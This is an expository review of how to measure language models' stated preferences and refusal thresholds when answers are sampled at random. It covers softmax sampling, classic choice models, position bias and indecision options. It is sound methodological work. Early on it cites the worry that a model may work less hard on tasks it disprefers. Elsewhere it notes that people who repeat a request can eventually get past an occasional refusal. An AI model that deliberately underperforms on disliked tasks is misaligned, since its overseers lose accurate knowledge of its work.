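# Measuring the stated preferences and refusal thresholds of language models when their answers are sampled at random

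## What a single answer from a language model can and cannot show

A language model writes by computing a probability distribution for each word and drawing the word at random from it. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, or refuse a request on one attempt and answer it fully on the next. To measure a model's preferences, or the point at which it starts to refuse, researchers have to separate what is constant in its behaviour from this randomness. Many of the methods come from economics and psychology, where researchers have long inferred preferences and perceptual thresholds from human choices that vary from trial to trial.

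Safety evaluators measure refusals to judge whether a model will turn down dangerous requests. Their benchmarks typically send each request once, and Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, objects that this treats one random outcome as the model's settled behaviour. Researchers who study models' values ask whether models have settled preferences at all. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, give practical reasons for asking: a model may work less hard on tasks it disprefers, its preferences may conflict with its user's, and preferences may support claims about the welfare of AI systems. People who delegate decisions to models also have money at stake. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point to models that negotiate, summarise information for lenders and advise households on saving. No instruction covers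 every tradeoff, so the rest depends on the model's default preferences. If those preferences are circular (x over y, y over z, z over x), a counterparty can lead the model through a cycle of trades and take a little money at each step.

### How a model draws an answer

Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the network assigns a raw score, the logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

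$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here u_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model can answer only A or B, and the logit of A is higher by 1. At temperature 1, the odds in favour of A are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the model answers A 73% of the time. Temperature 0.5 doubles the effective gap and raises the share of A to 88%. Temperature 2 halves the gap and lowers the share to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of A approaches 100%. Dividing by zero is undefined, so at a temperature of zero the software takes the highest-scoring token every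 time, which is called greedy decoding.

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, equals the logit gap divided by the temperature. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely and moves further from zero as one becomes more likely than the other. Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling exactly matches the random utility model, a standard economic model of noisy choice.

Top-p is a second setting that changes the distribution. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. In the example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps both answers. A top-p of 0.7 keeps only A, because A's 73% already exceeds the threshold, so B is never sampled despite its original 27% probability.

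The random draws come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce but no more representative. Commercial services may not reproduce an answer even with a fixed seed. Google Cloud, for example, promises only a best effort to return the same response. Greedy decoding uses no random draws, but its output can also vary in practice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberate sampling from the small numerical differences that hardware and server load introduce. The term "sampling noise" refers only to the variation between answers to an identical prompt that comes from random token selection.

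### Preferences and refusals as probabilities

A choice probability is the probability that a model picks one option over another for a fixed prompt and fixed settings. When the answer is a single token, an investigator with access to the logits can compute this probability directly. Buchanan and Foster do so for seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network, by making each model reply with one letter. For longer answers, the probability of choosing A is the total probability of every text that amounts to choosing A, and nobody can list all those texts. Models that reason before they answer add a further difficulty, because the reasoning is also sampled at random and a new run may reason differently and reach a different choice. In these cases, the practical method is to ask many times and count how often the model picks each option.

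Wang and colleagues treat a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them leave aside whether models are conscious or feel pleasure. A disposition concerns what a model would do over many occasions, so a choice probability describes it better than a single answer does.

Researchers also distinguish a model's stated preference, which it reports when asked directly, from its revealed preference, which they infer from its choices in a concrete situation. They disagree about how concrete the situation has to be. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state in response to abstract prompts with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues require the choice to have consequences. If a model is told that it controls a runaway trolley and must pick a track, they count its reply as a hypothetical answer because the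 reply has no consequences. In their own experiments, each model had to choose between two tasks and then start work on the one it chose. This stricter definition has a clear rationale, but it limits the method to choices that an experimenter can carry out.

When a language model is forced to choose between two options, a single answer of A may reflect a strong preference, a near-tie, or a question the model has no settled way of answering. *Mind the Gap* (2026) criticizes studies that compare stated with revealed preferences for using forced binary prompts, which do not separate preference strength, indifference and uncertainty. Repeating the prompt recovers some of this information. It distinguishes a model that picks A in 52 of 100 runs from one that picks it in 97, but the count of 52 alone cannot show whether the model is indifferent or uncertain.

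The refusal rate is likewise the share of repeated answers to one request that are refusals. Larsen uses a second language model, called a judge model, to classify every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The refusal threshold is the point on a graded scale of requests at which the refusal rate reaches a stated level, usually one half.

In an invented example, five requests about locks run from how a lock works to how to open a particular neighbour's door, and a model refuses them 2%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 98% of the time. The threshold is at the third request. An evaluator who sends each request once will see the model answer the first three and refuse the last two in 39% of attempts, and answer the first two and refuse the last three in another 39%. In 13% of attempts, the model will refuse a milder request and answer a more serious one, so no clean boundary appears.

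On commercial services, some refusals come from outside the language model. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 runs with safety classifiers, programs that screen requests, and a declined request comes back with a "refusal" marker. Customers can have the service pass declined requests to another model. A refusal rate from such a service therefore measures the model and its filters together. If customers use the option to pass requests on, some of the recorded answers come from a different model.

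### Two models that look alike

Suppose two models face the same question at temperature 1. The first picks A 55% of the time and the second picks it 99% of the time. This difference matters a lot to someone delegating a decision, because the first model's choice is close to a coin toss. Yet if an investigator asks each model once, there is a 54% chance that both will answer A and the investigator will see no difference between them.

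A single A is weak evidence about which model produced it. If an investigator initially considers the two models equally likely, an A should raise the probability of the second to only 64%. A single B would be far more informative, since the first model is 45 times as likely to give one, but even the first model gives a B less than half the time. Ten answers are nearly conclusive, because the second model gives ten As in a row with probability 90%, while the first does so about once in 400 attempts.

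Greedy decoding removes the difference between the two models' answers because it always picks the option with the higher logit, whether the gap between A and B is about 0.2, as in the first model, or about 4.6, as in the second. The table gives the share of A for both models and for the earlier example with a gap of 1.

| Logit gap in favour of A | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
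|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (first model) | 100% | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 1 (earlier example) | 100% | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 4.6 (second model) | 100% | 99.99% | 99% | 91% |

A thousand greedy runs would produce a thousand As from each model and add nothing to the first run. Using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, Larsen collected five answers to each harmful request at each temperature and checked how often a single answer carried the same label as the majority of the five. Agreement was 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. The first figure shows that repeated greedy runs usually give the same label, but not that this label matches what users receive at temperature 1. The second figure somewhat overstates agreement, because the single answer is one of the five that determine the majority.

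When answers are longer than one token, greedy decoding can produce the model's less common behaviour. Suppose a model opens its reply with "Sure" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 35% and "Unfortunately" 25%, and that it complies after "Sure" and refuses after the other two. The model always complies under greedy decoding but refuses in 60% of runs when sampled at temperature 1.

A single answer can show that an outcome is possible, such as a model giving working instructions for a dangerous act. That may be what matters most to a safety evaluator, because people can repeat a request. If a model grants a request 1% of the time, about 63% of people who try it a hundred times will succeed at least once. A single refusal does not show that compliance is impossible or even rare, since a model that complies in 30% of runs will still refuse most of the time.

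### What "stable" can mean

In the simplest sense, a preference is stable if the model gives the same answer whenever the same prompt is repeated under the same settings. By this definition, the 99% model's preference is stable and the 55% model's is not. But the 55% rate may itself be constant, so that asking the question a thousand times this month and a thousand times next month gives about 550 As each time. Joshi and colleagues call this distributional reproducibility and distinguish it from bitwise determinism, where every run yields exactly the same output, and from semantic stability, where the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Only the meaning matters for refusals, because two differently worded refusals are the same decision.

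A model can give a consistent answer when a question is repeated and still change its answer when the question is reworded or its options are reordered or relabeled. Buchanan and Foster offered models a choice between two identical investment portfolios labeled A and B. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, put almost all its probability on one of the two letters. Repeating that prompt would produce the same letter almost every time, but this would be evidence of a preference for the letter, since the portfolios were identical.

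Stability across contexts means that a model's choice between the same options holds when their surroundings change, such as when another option is added, the model is assigned a different role, or a real task replaces an abstract question. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other shifted in all twelve models they tested. The models' rankings were steadier than the strength of their preferences. Some sensitivity to context is desirable. A model that refuses a question about poisons from an anonymous user but answers it for a hospital is responding to a relevant fact, so an investigator has to decide in advance which changes should not affect the answer.

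The last sense is stability across decoding settings. For a one-token choice, changing the temperature cannot change which answer is more likely, but it does change the choice probability, as the table shows, so a percentage reported without its temperature is incomplete. Outside investigators cannot run this comparison on many current models. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 5 sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove both settings, along with requests for token probabilities, whenever a model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra always reasons before answering, so investigators can estimate its choice probability only from repeated answers at the default settings. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores custom values, so an investigator who sets the temperature to zero gets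 ordinary random samples and may mistake them for greedy answers.

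## Models of noisy choice

A choice probability measures how often a language model picks an option, but investigators usually want to know how strongly it prefers that option. Inferring strength from frequency requires an assumption about where the variation comes from. The standard choice models divide each choice into a stable part, the value of each option, and a random part that changes from one choice to the next. Psychologists and economists built these models to describe people, and they differ mainly in the distribution they assume for the random part.

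### Thurstone's fluctuating judgments

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began with people who compare things that are hard to rank, such as samples of handwriting. One person who compares the same two samples many times will not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each sample makes an impression whose strength fluctuates around a typical level, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. The typical level is the sample's value on the scale. If the impressions of x and y have means μ_x and μ_y, standard deviations σ_x and σ_y, and correlation r, the probability of choosing x is

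$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2r\sigma_x\sigma_y}}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The full formula has too many unknowns for most uses, so Thurstone set out a series of simpler cases. The simplest, Case V, gives every item the same amount of noise. If each impression has a variance of 1 and the impressions are uncorrelated, the difference between two impressions has a variance of 2. If x lies one unit above y, the person then chooses x with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%. Thurstone adopted the normal curve because it agreed closely with the data, and suggested that others try different shapes.

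### Luce's ratio rule and McFadden's logit

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started from the choice probabilities themselves instead of a hidden process. Luce's Choice Axiom requires that removing options from a menu leave the relative odds of the remaining options unchanged. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates Luce's main result: probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when each option has a positive weight v and the probability of choosing i from a menu S is

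$$P_S(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

For example, if three options have weights of 6, 3 and 1, a person chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the third option disappears, the shares of the other two become 67% and 33%, and the odds between them stay at 2 to 1.

For two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Writing each weight as v = exp(u) turns it into a function of the difference in values:

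$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{v_x}{v_x+v_y} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(u_x-u_y))}$$

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models in a common form, where the probability of choosing x over y is F(μ_x − μ_y). The models differ only in F, which is a cumulative normal curve in Thurstone's model and a logistic curve in Bradley–Terry. With the logistic curve, x is chosen 73% of the time if μ_x exceeds μ_y by 1.

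The two curves are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a person chooses x over y 76% of the time and y over z 76% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts that the person will choose x over z 92% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 91%. An experimenter would need more than 2,000 choices between x and z to tell with any confidence which prediction is more accurate.

Luce's axiom has a weakness on larger menus, which the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. In the usual illustration, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Under the axiom, the odds between the car and the blue bus stay even, so each of the three options has a probability of one third, but most people would expect the commuter to still drive half the time.

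The economist Daniel McFadden gave Luce's formula an economic interpretation in the early 1970s. In his model, each person picks the option with the highest utility, but the analyst observes only some of what determines that utility, such as the price and duration of a journey. The noise represents the rest. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that variation in people's tastes leads to choice probabilities that depend predictably on each option's attributes. The analyst writes the observed part of utility as a formula in those attributes and estimates its coefficients from people's choices.

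Thurstone attributed the noise in choices to variation within one person, while McFadden attributed it partly to differences between people. Both interpretations also arise when a language model makes the choices.

### Why softmax sampling is a logit model

The proof by Buchanan and Foster that softmax sampling matches McFadden's model starts by giving each token i a total utility. This is the sum of its logit and a noise term, with the temperature T setting the size of the noise:

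$$U_i = u_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

The noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The proof shows that token i's probability of having the highest total equals its softmax probability.

Suppose that the noise on token i happens to equal z. Token i beats token j if ε_j is below (u_i − u_j)/T + z. By the Gumbel formula, the probability of this is

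$$\exp\left(-e^{-z}\,e^{(u_j-u_i)/T}\right)$$

Because the noise terms are independent, the probability that token i beats all its rivals is the product of these expressions. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives

$$\exp\left(-e^{-z}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{(u_j-u_i)/T}\right)$$

The value z is itself random, with density exp(−z)·exp(−exp(−z)), so the next step is to multiply by this density and integrate over z. The second factor of the density is exactly the term that the sum leaves out for j = i. The sum can therefore run over the whole vocabulary. Call this full sum K and substitute t = exp(−z):

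$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-z}\exp(-Ke^{-z})\,dz = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u_i/T) gives the softmax formula.

Yellott's proof of an older theorem by Holman and Marley gives an intuitive version of the same argument. Each option has a timer that rings after a random, exponentially distributed wait, and better options have faster timers. The probability that an option's timer rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula.

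Yellott also proved that only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom when people choose among three options as well as between pairs. If they choose only between pairs, other noise distributions produce exactly the same probabilities. An economist who studies human choices has to assume a noise distribution, but for one sampled token, the softmax rule determines it.

The equivalence concerns probabilities, so the software need not add Gumbel noise. The noise term covers only token sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other sources of variation that the term leaves out, such as changes in the documents that a system retrieves before it answers.

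The menu in the proof is the model's entire vocabulary, not just the letters A and B. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. An investigator can discard those replies without distorting the comparison between A and B, because within one prompt their softmax odds do not depend on any other token.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares the two ways of observing a choice in a simulated market for nappies. At temperature 1 and a price of 31 cents, the average probability that the model gave to Pampers over 1,000 runs was nearly identical to the share of runs in which it chose them. The sampled choices varied much more from run to run than the probabilities did, because each choice counts as either 0 or 1.

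### The problem of scale

Values and temperature enter the softmax formula only as a ratio, so doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged. We can therefore use sampled choices to estimate the difference in value divided by the temperature, (u_x − u_y)/T, but not the difference or the temperature separately. A model that chooses x over y 88% of the time could have a value difference of 1 at temperature 0.5 or 2 at temperature 1.

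An investigator who knows the temperature can either keep it constant across all comparisons or multiply the log-odds by it. After multiplication, shares of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5 both give a gap of 1. A published gap still means little unless the paper states its convention, as the table shows for a gap of 1.

| Model and convention | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|
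| Thurstone, variance of 1 for each option | 76% |
| Thurstone, variance of 1 for the difference (as in Cattelan) | 84% |
| Bradley–Terry, or softmax at temperature 1 | 73% |
| Softmax at temperature 0.5 | 88% |

Comparisons between language models have the same problem. Buchanan and Foster estimate that, at temperature 1, one extra percentage point of expected return raises the log-odds of choosing a portfolio by 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. If two portfolios score equally on risk and one returns five points more, these estimates imply that Gemma picks it 99.9% of the time and Llama 55%. This difference does not show that Llama hardly values money, because at a temperature of about 0.026 it would respond to return as sharply as Gemma does at 1. The rate at which a model gives up return to avoid risk is a safer basis for comparison, because it is a ratio of two coefficients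 and the scale cancels out.

Thurstone found that equal percentages imply equal distances between options only if the noise is the same for every pair. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, specimen B beats A in 71% of judgments, and C beats B in 71%. Yet the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B, because impressions of each specimen fluctuate more than impressions of the one below it.

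Multiplying the log-odds by the temperature works only when each answer is a single token. The model in the earlier example opens with "Sure" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 35% and "Unfortunately" 25%, and refuses after the last two. At temperature 1 its log-odds of compliance are −0.41. At temperature 0.5 the share of "Sure" rises to 46%, and the log-odds times the temperature are −0.07. The two results differ because refusal is split between two openings, and lowering the temperature increases the share of the single most likely opening. The same problem occurs on a small scale when the letter A has several token forms, such as with and without a leading space.

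The log-probabilities that some services return with an answer are also easy to misread. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the OpenAI interface and the open-source server vLLM typically compute them from the raw logits, as if the temperature were 1, whatever temperature the sampler used. Someone who samples at 0.5 and multiplies these figures by 0.5 to correct for temperature will therefore report half the true gap between two options' logits.

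*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that the average values it fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated above 0.99 across temperature settings. This is good evidence that the relative positions of the options stayed nearly the same, but it does not show that the strength of preference did, because a correlation does not change when every value doubles.

The scale also has no natural zero. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical answers to every comparison even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. A language model's choices between tasks therefore cannot show by themselves whether it would rather do neither.

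### What a 66% share can mean

Cattelan analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared universities for a semester abroad. The fitted Thurstone model gives London a 66% chance of being preferred to Paris. Most of these students may have had firm preferences, in which case the percentage reflects differences between students. If a single language model picks x over y in 66% of runs, the result can be read in at least three ways.

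One explanation is that the language model has a single ordering, with x above y, and makes errors in applying it. The 34% of runs in which it picks y are then mistakes by that ordering, and a user who delegates the choice should want fewer of them. Lowering the temperature would make them less frequent if the choice takes one token.

Alternatively, the model may draw one of several orderings at random on each run and follow it. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) uses this structure for a population of users, each with their own ranking or set of Luce weights. The same mathematics fits one model that changes its ranking from run to run. A mixture of orderings can produce majorities that no single ordering could. Suppose a model ranks three options in the order x, y, z in a third of runs, y, z, x in another third, and z, x, y in the rest. It then prefers x to y, y to z,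 and z to x, each in two thirds of runs. Under Luce's rule, the first two results would imply 4-to-1 odds for x over z, but the actual odds are 2 to 1 for z over x.

When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning can plausibly vary between runs and almost determine the answer in each one. If, for example, 70% of reasoning texts lead a model to answer A with 99% probability and the other 30% lead it to answer B with 99% probability, it answers A in about 70% of runs, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.8. But the log-odds of A at the final letter of any one run would be either 4.6 or −4.6, so an investigator who relied on a single run would greatly overstate the strength of the preference and might get its direction wrong.

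The third possibility is that the model is nearly indifferent between x and y. At temperature 1, a 66% share of a one-token choice corresponds to a logit gap of only 0.66, which a trivial change to the prompt can reverse. If new wording shifts the log-odds by 1 towards y, the share of x falls from 66% to 42%, whereas a 99% share falls only to 97%. Buchanan and Foster find that unstable preference strength shows up in choices only near indifference. A nearly indifferent model loses little by picking y, but a model that picks y by mistake may lose a lot. The percentage is not enough to distinguish these two cases, because a large difference in value with a lot of noise gives the same share as a small difference with little noise.

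The psychologist Michael Birnbaum developed true-and-error models, which use repeated answers to the same question to distinguish slips from real changes of preference. In the simplest version, a person truly prefers x on a given occasion with probability p and gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. If the experimenter asks the question twice on each occasion, the two answers disagree only when exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e) whatever the person truly prefers.

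Suppose a person chooses between x and y twice on each occasion, x gets 66% of all answers, and the two answers disagree on 18% of occasions. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 gives an error rate, e, of 10%. If p is the share of occasions on which the person truly preferred x, the overall share of x equals p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The person therefore truly preferred x on 70% of occasions and y on 30%. If the person had always preferred x and made errors 34% of the time, x would still get 66% of answers, but the two answers would disagree on 45% of occasions.

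With a language model, this method requires the repeated answers to share something that could hold a preference steady, such as one reasoning text from which the investigator samples the final answer several times. If each request instead starts a fresh conversation with the same prompt, nothing carries over between answers. A model that chooses one of two options 66% of the time will then give different answers in 45% of pairs, whatever causes the variation. In the reasoning example above, two answers from the same text would differ about 2% of the time and two answers from separate runs about 42%, so nearly all the variation would come from the reasoning. Asking twice within one conversation is a poor substitute because the first answer is in the model's context and the model may simply repeat it, so the errors are no longer independent.

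### Whether a logit is a value

The softmax proof does not depend on what the tokens mean. It also applies when a model completes "The capital of France is" and gives Paris a much higher logit than Lyon, which nobody would take as a preference for Paris. McFadden (1976) similarly warned in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that analysts of human data can use, or misuse, the logit formula without any theory of choice.

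The way a network computes logits strengthens the objection. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the network multiplies a vector representing the text so far by a learned vector for each candidate token. Training adjusts the learned vectors so that tokens likely to come next score higher. A high logit for A may therefore reflect the option labelled A, but may also reflect how often the letter A follows similar text.

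Buchanan and Foster state the extra assumption that links the two. For token i in prompt x, they write the logit as

$$u_i(x) = \kappa V_i(x) + \zeta(x)$$

where V is the value, κ is a positive constant that converts value into logit units, and ζ is a shift that affects every token in the prompt equally. The shift cancels out of every comparison. The constant κ must be the same in all the prompts, or a gap of 1 in one prompt would not match a gap of 1 in another. To count as a stable preference, V must also belong to the option itself, so that it does not change with the option's label, its position or the other options on the menu.

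Testing the Luce rule requires comparing choices across menus, because some set of Luce weights will fit any list of positive probabilities from a single prompt. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that testing Luce's original axiom requires data from every possible menu and that a later version requires data from every pair, which most experiments cannot supply.

Buchanan and Foster's results partly support the assumption. After they averaged out the effect of label position, expected return and risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logit gaps of seven open-weight models. That result would be unlikely if the logits reflected only a bias toward certain letters. The assumption holds less well when the menu changes. On an index where 1 means that adding an inferior third portfolio left the odds between the original two unchanged, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.92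 and Gemma 4 31B only 0.12. For a single menu, 0.92 would mean that the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.12 by a factor of about 15. A value gap measured on Gemma with two options is therefore a poor predictor of its odds between the same two options when there are three.

They also tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B after training it to follow a utility function with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0045. They estimated a coefficient of 0.00456 from portfolios the model had not seen in training. This shows that the method can recover a value that the logits encode. But it would also return a coefficient for a model whose logits encoded no such value, so the estimate can be trusted only if the model's choices stay consistent when the labels and menu change.

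## Asking the preference question

The probability that a model chooses an option is specific to the prompt used to measure it. Before collecting answers, an investigator has to decide whether to ask for a choice or a rating, how to label and order the options, whether the model may say that neither is better, and how to count replies that contain no choice. The task in which the question appears can also change the result.

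### Choices and ratings

A forced-choice prompt offers two options and asks the model to choose one. The prompt in *Utility Engineering* describes two states of the world as Option A and Option B, asks the model which it would prefer, and tells it to reply with only "A" or "B". A rating prompt shows one option at a time and asks for a score, for example from 1 to 10.

Rating 50 outcomes takes 50 questions, while comparing every pair takes 1,225. Ratings can also reveal that a model dislikes both options, which a forced choice cannot. But a 7 in one conversation may not mean the same as a 7 in another. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that models struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently, whereas a comparison needs no shared scale. Researchers turned to forced choice partly for this reason, after results from questionnaires written for people shifted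 with the prompt's language, the question order and the response format.

The investigator also decides whether the model may reason before it chooses. Buchanan and Foster did not allow reasoning in their main experiment. With open-weight models, they began the model's reply with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token would be the letter. Trhlik and colleagues gave each model up to 768 tokens for reasoning. Allowing reasoning is closer to ordinary use, although they found the same broad patterns when they repeated their experiments with single-token answers.

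### Labels and order

A model might favour the letter A whatever it stands for. Buchanan and Foster tested this by replacing the letters with randomly selected tokens, and found no meaningful difference in their results. *Utility Engineering* compared labels such as A and B, Red and Blue, 1 and 2, and X and Y, and found that the values it fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across the different labels. The choice of symbols therefore seems to matter little.

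The order of the options matters more. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They used 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. In one check they described Patient B before Patient A, while keeping each patient's letter the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku then switched its preferred patient in five of the 14 pairs, GPT-4o in one and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. The switches occurred only where the patients had different numbers of dependents, an attribute that some models treated inconsistently.

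The most direct test of position bias is to offer a model two identical portfolios. Buchanan and Foster did this with 170 different portfolios. An unbiased model would give each letter half the probability. The table converts their index into the average share of whichever letter the model favoured.

| Model | Share of the favoured letter, identical portfolios |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3 14B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | over 99.9% |
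| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3 8B | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Ministral 3 8B | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |

Nine of the twelve models favoured one of two identical portfolios almost as consistently as a model with a very strong preference would favour one of two different ones. For the Claude and GPT models, the shares come from 20 sampled answers per portfolio. In samples that small, an unbiased model would give about 59% of its answers to whichever option it happened to choose more often, so chance cannot explain shares above 95%.

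The favoured letter differs between models and can change from one prompt to the next. Six of the seven open-weight models leaned towards the first option on average, and Gemma 4 leaned towards the second. Qwen 3 8B leaned towards the first option in one set of portfolio pairs and towards the second in another. An investigator therefore cannot measure the bias once and subtract the same amount from every result.

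Position also decides some choices between different options. Buchanan and Foster showed the seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons. When the higher return came with a higher risk, it happened in 14% of comparisons, and when the two portfolios had about equal value to the model, in 42%. The 14% figure contradicts Buchanan and Foster's conclusion that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only between identical portfolios.

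Letting a model reason first does not reliably reduce the effect of position. In the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested both ways, the position bonus grew relative to the influence of the portfolios' returns when the models reasoned. For Llama 3.1 8B, putting a portfolio in the favoured position had about the same effect as adding 4.5 percentage points to its expected return without reasoning, and 14 points with it.

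### Correcting for position

Suppose a model's true log-odds of choosing x over y are 0.5, and coming first adds 2 to an option's log-odds. When x comes first, its log-odds are 2.5 and the model picks it 92% of the time. When x comes second, its log-odds are −1.5 and the model picks it 18% of the time. An investigator who used only one order would find a strong preference for x or for y, depending on which came first.

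Buchanan and Foster ask each question in both orders and take half the difference of the log-odds:

$$\Delta z = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right)$$

Here Δu is the log-odds of A over B in the original order, and Δu^mirror is the log-odds of A over B after the options swap places. In the example, x is A in the original order, so the log-odds are 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. In the mirrored order y is A, so the log-odds are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Half the difference is 0.5, the true gap, because the bonus has the same sign in both orders and cancels. Half the sum is 2, the bonus. Taking half the difference is the same as averaging the log-odds of x over y across the two orders.

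Other ways of combining the two orders give different answers:

| Method | Estimated share of x |
|---|---|
| Ask only with x first | 92% |
| Ask only with x second | 18% |
| Average the two probabilities | 55% |
| Keep only pairs of answers that agree across orders | 73% |
| Average the log-odds | 62% |

*Utility Engineering* pools the answers from both orders, which amounts to averaging the probabilities. Averaging gets the direction of the preference right but understates its strength, and the error grows with the bonus. With a bonus of 5, the average would be 50.3%, which looks like indifference. A pooled share of 50% could also come from either a model that chooses at random in each order or one that always picks the first option. The 55% in the table is still useful because it is how often the model would pick x if users listed the options in random order.

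Keeping only the answers that agree across orders has the opposite effect and exaggerates the strength of a preference. In the example, the model picks x in both orders 17% of the time and y in both orders 6% of the time, so x wins 73% of the pairs that remain. The log-odds of x winning these pairs are exactly twice the true gap, whatever the size of the bonus. Trhlik and colleagues applied this filter in one of their tests and kept about 80% of the trials. The filter suited their purpose of detecting changes between contexts.

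The half-difference works only if the bonus is the same in both orders of a pair, although it may differ between pairs. It also needs finite log-odds, so it cannot be calculated from counts if a model answers A 20 times out of 20. For models whose logits they could not see, Buchanan and Foster instead fitted one average bonus to all the portfolio pairs. This makes the stronger assumption that the bonus is the same for every pair, which their results for open-weight models suggest is often false.

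### Allowing indecision

An investigator can add an option such as "equal" or "it depends" so that a model with no preference does not have to state one. In a separate experiment, Dickerson and colleagues added "Flip a coin" as a third option alongside the two patients and gave each model the 14 pairs 60 times at temperature 1. The models rarely chose the coin, and much less often than people had in an earlier study. In further runs at temperatures of 0 and 2, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B never chose it.

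This does not show that the models had firm preferences in every case. In the main experiment, each model could see its earlier answers in the conversation. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question separately, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin for two of the pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so for one.

The models also show little hesitation when they are repeatedly forced to choose. Without the coin option, between 0.2% and 6% of each model's answers went against that model's own majority. Among people, 17% of answers went against the human majority, but that figure measures disagreement between people rather than variation in one person's answers. Together with the models' rare use of the coin, these results show that the models usually commit to one patient even where people disagree.

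A model can also learn to say that it is undecided without learning when to say it. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the models expressed indecision before this training, and all four did afterwards. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the cases where the person had made no choice.

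The wording of the neutral option affects what it measures. "Equal" expresses indifference, while "it depends" suggests that the question lacks information. Choosing a coin flip might express a moral preference for giving both patients an equal chance. Investigators who want to distinguish these cases have to offer them as separate answers. They also need to vary the order when there are three or more options. Dickerson and colleagues always listed the coin between the two patients.

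Asking both the forced question and the version with a neutral option is safer than inferring one result from the other. As Buchanan and Foster found with portfolios, adding a third option can change the odds between the original two. Offering a neutral option can also change how closely a model's stated preferences match its behaviour. Neutral answers are more credible if they cluster on pairs that split almost evenly in the forced version.

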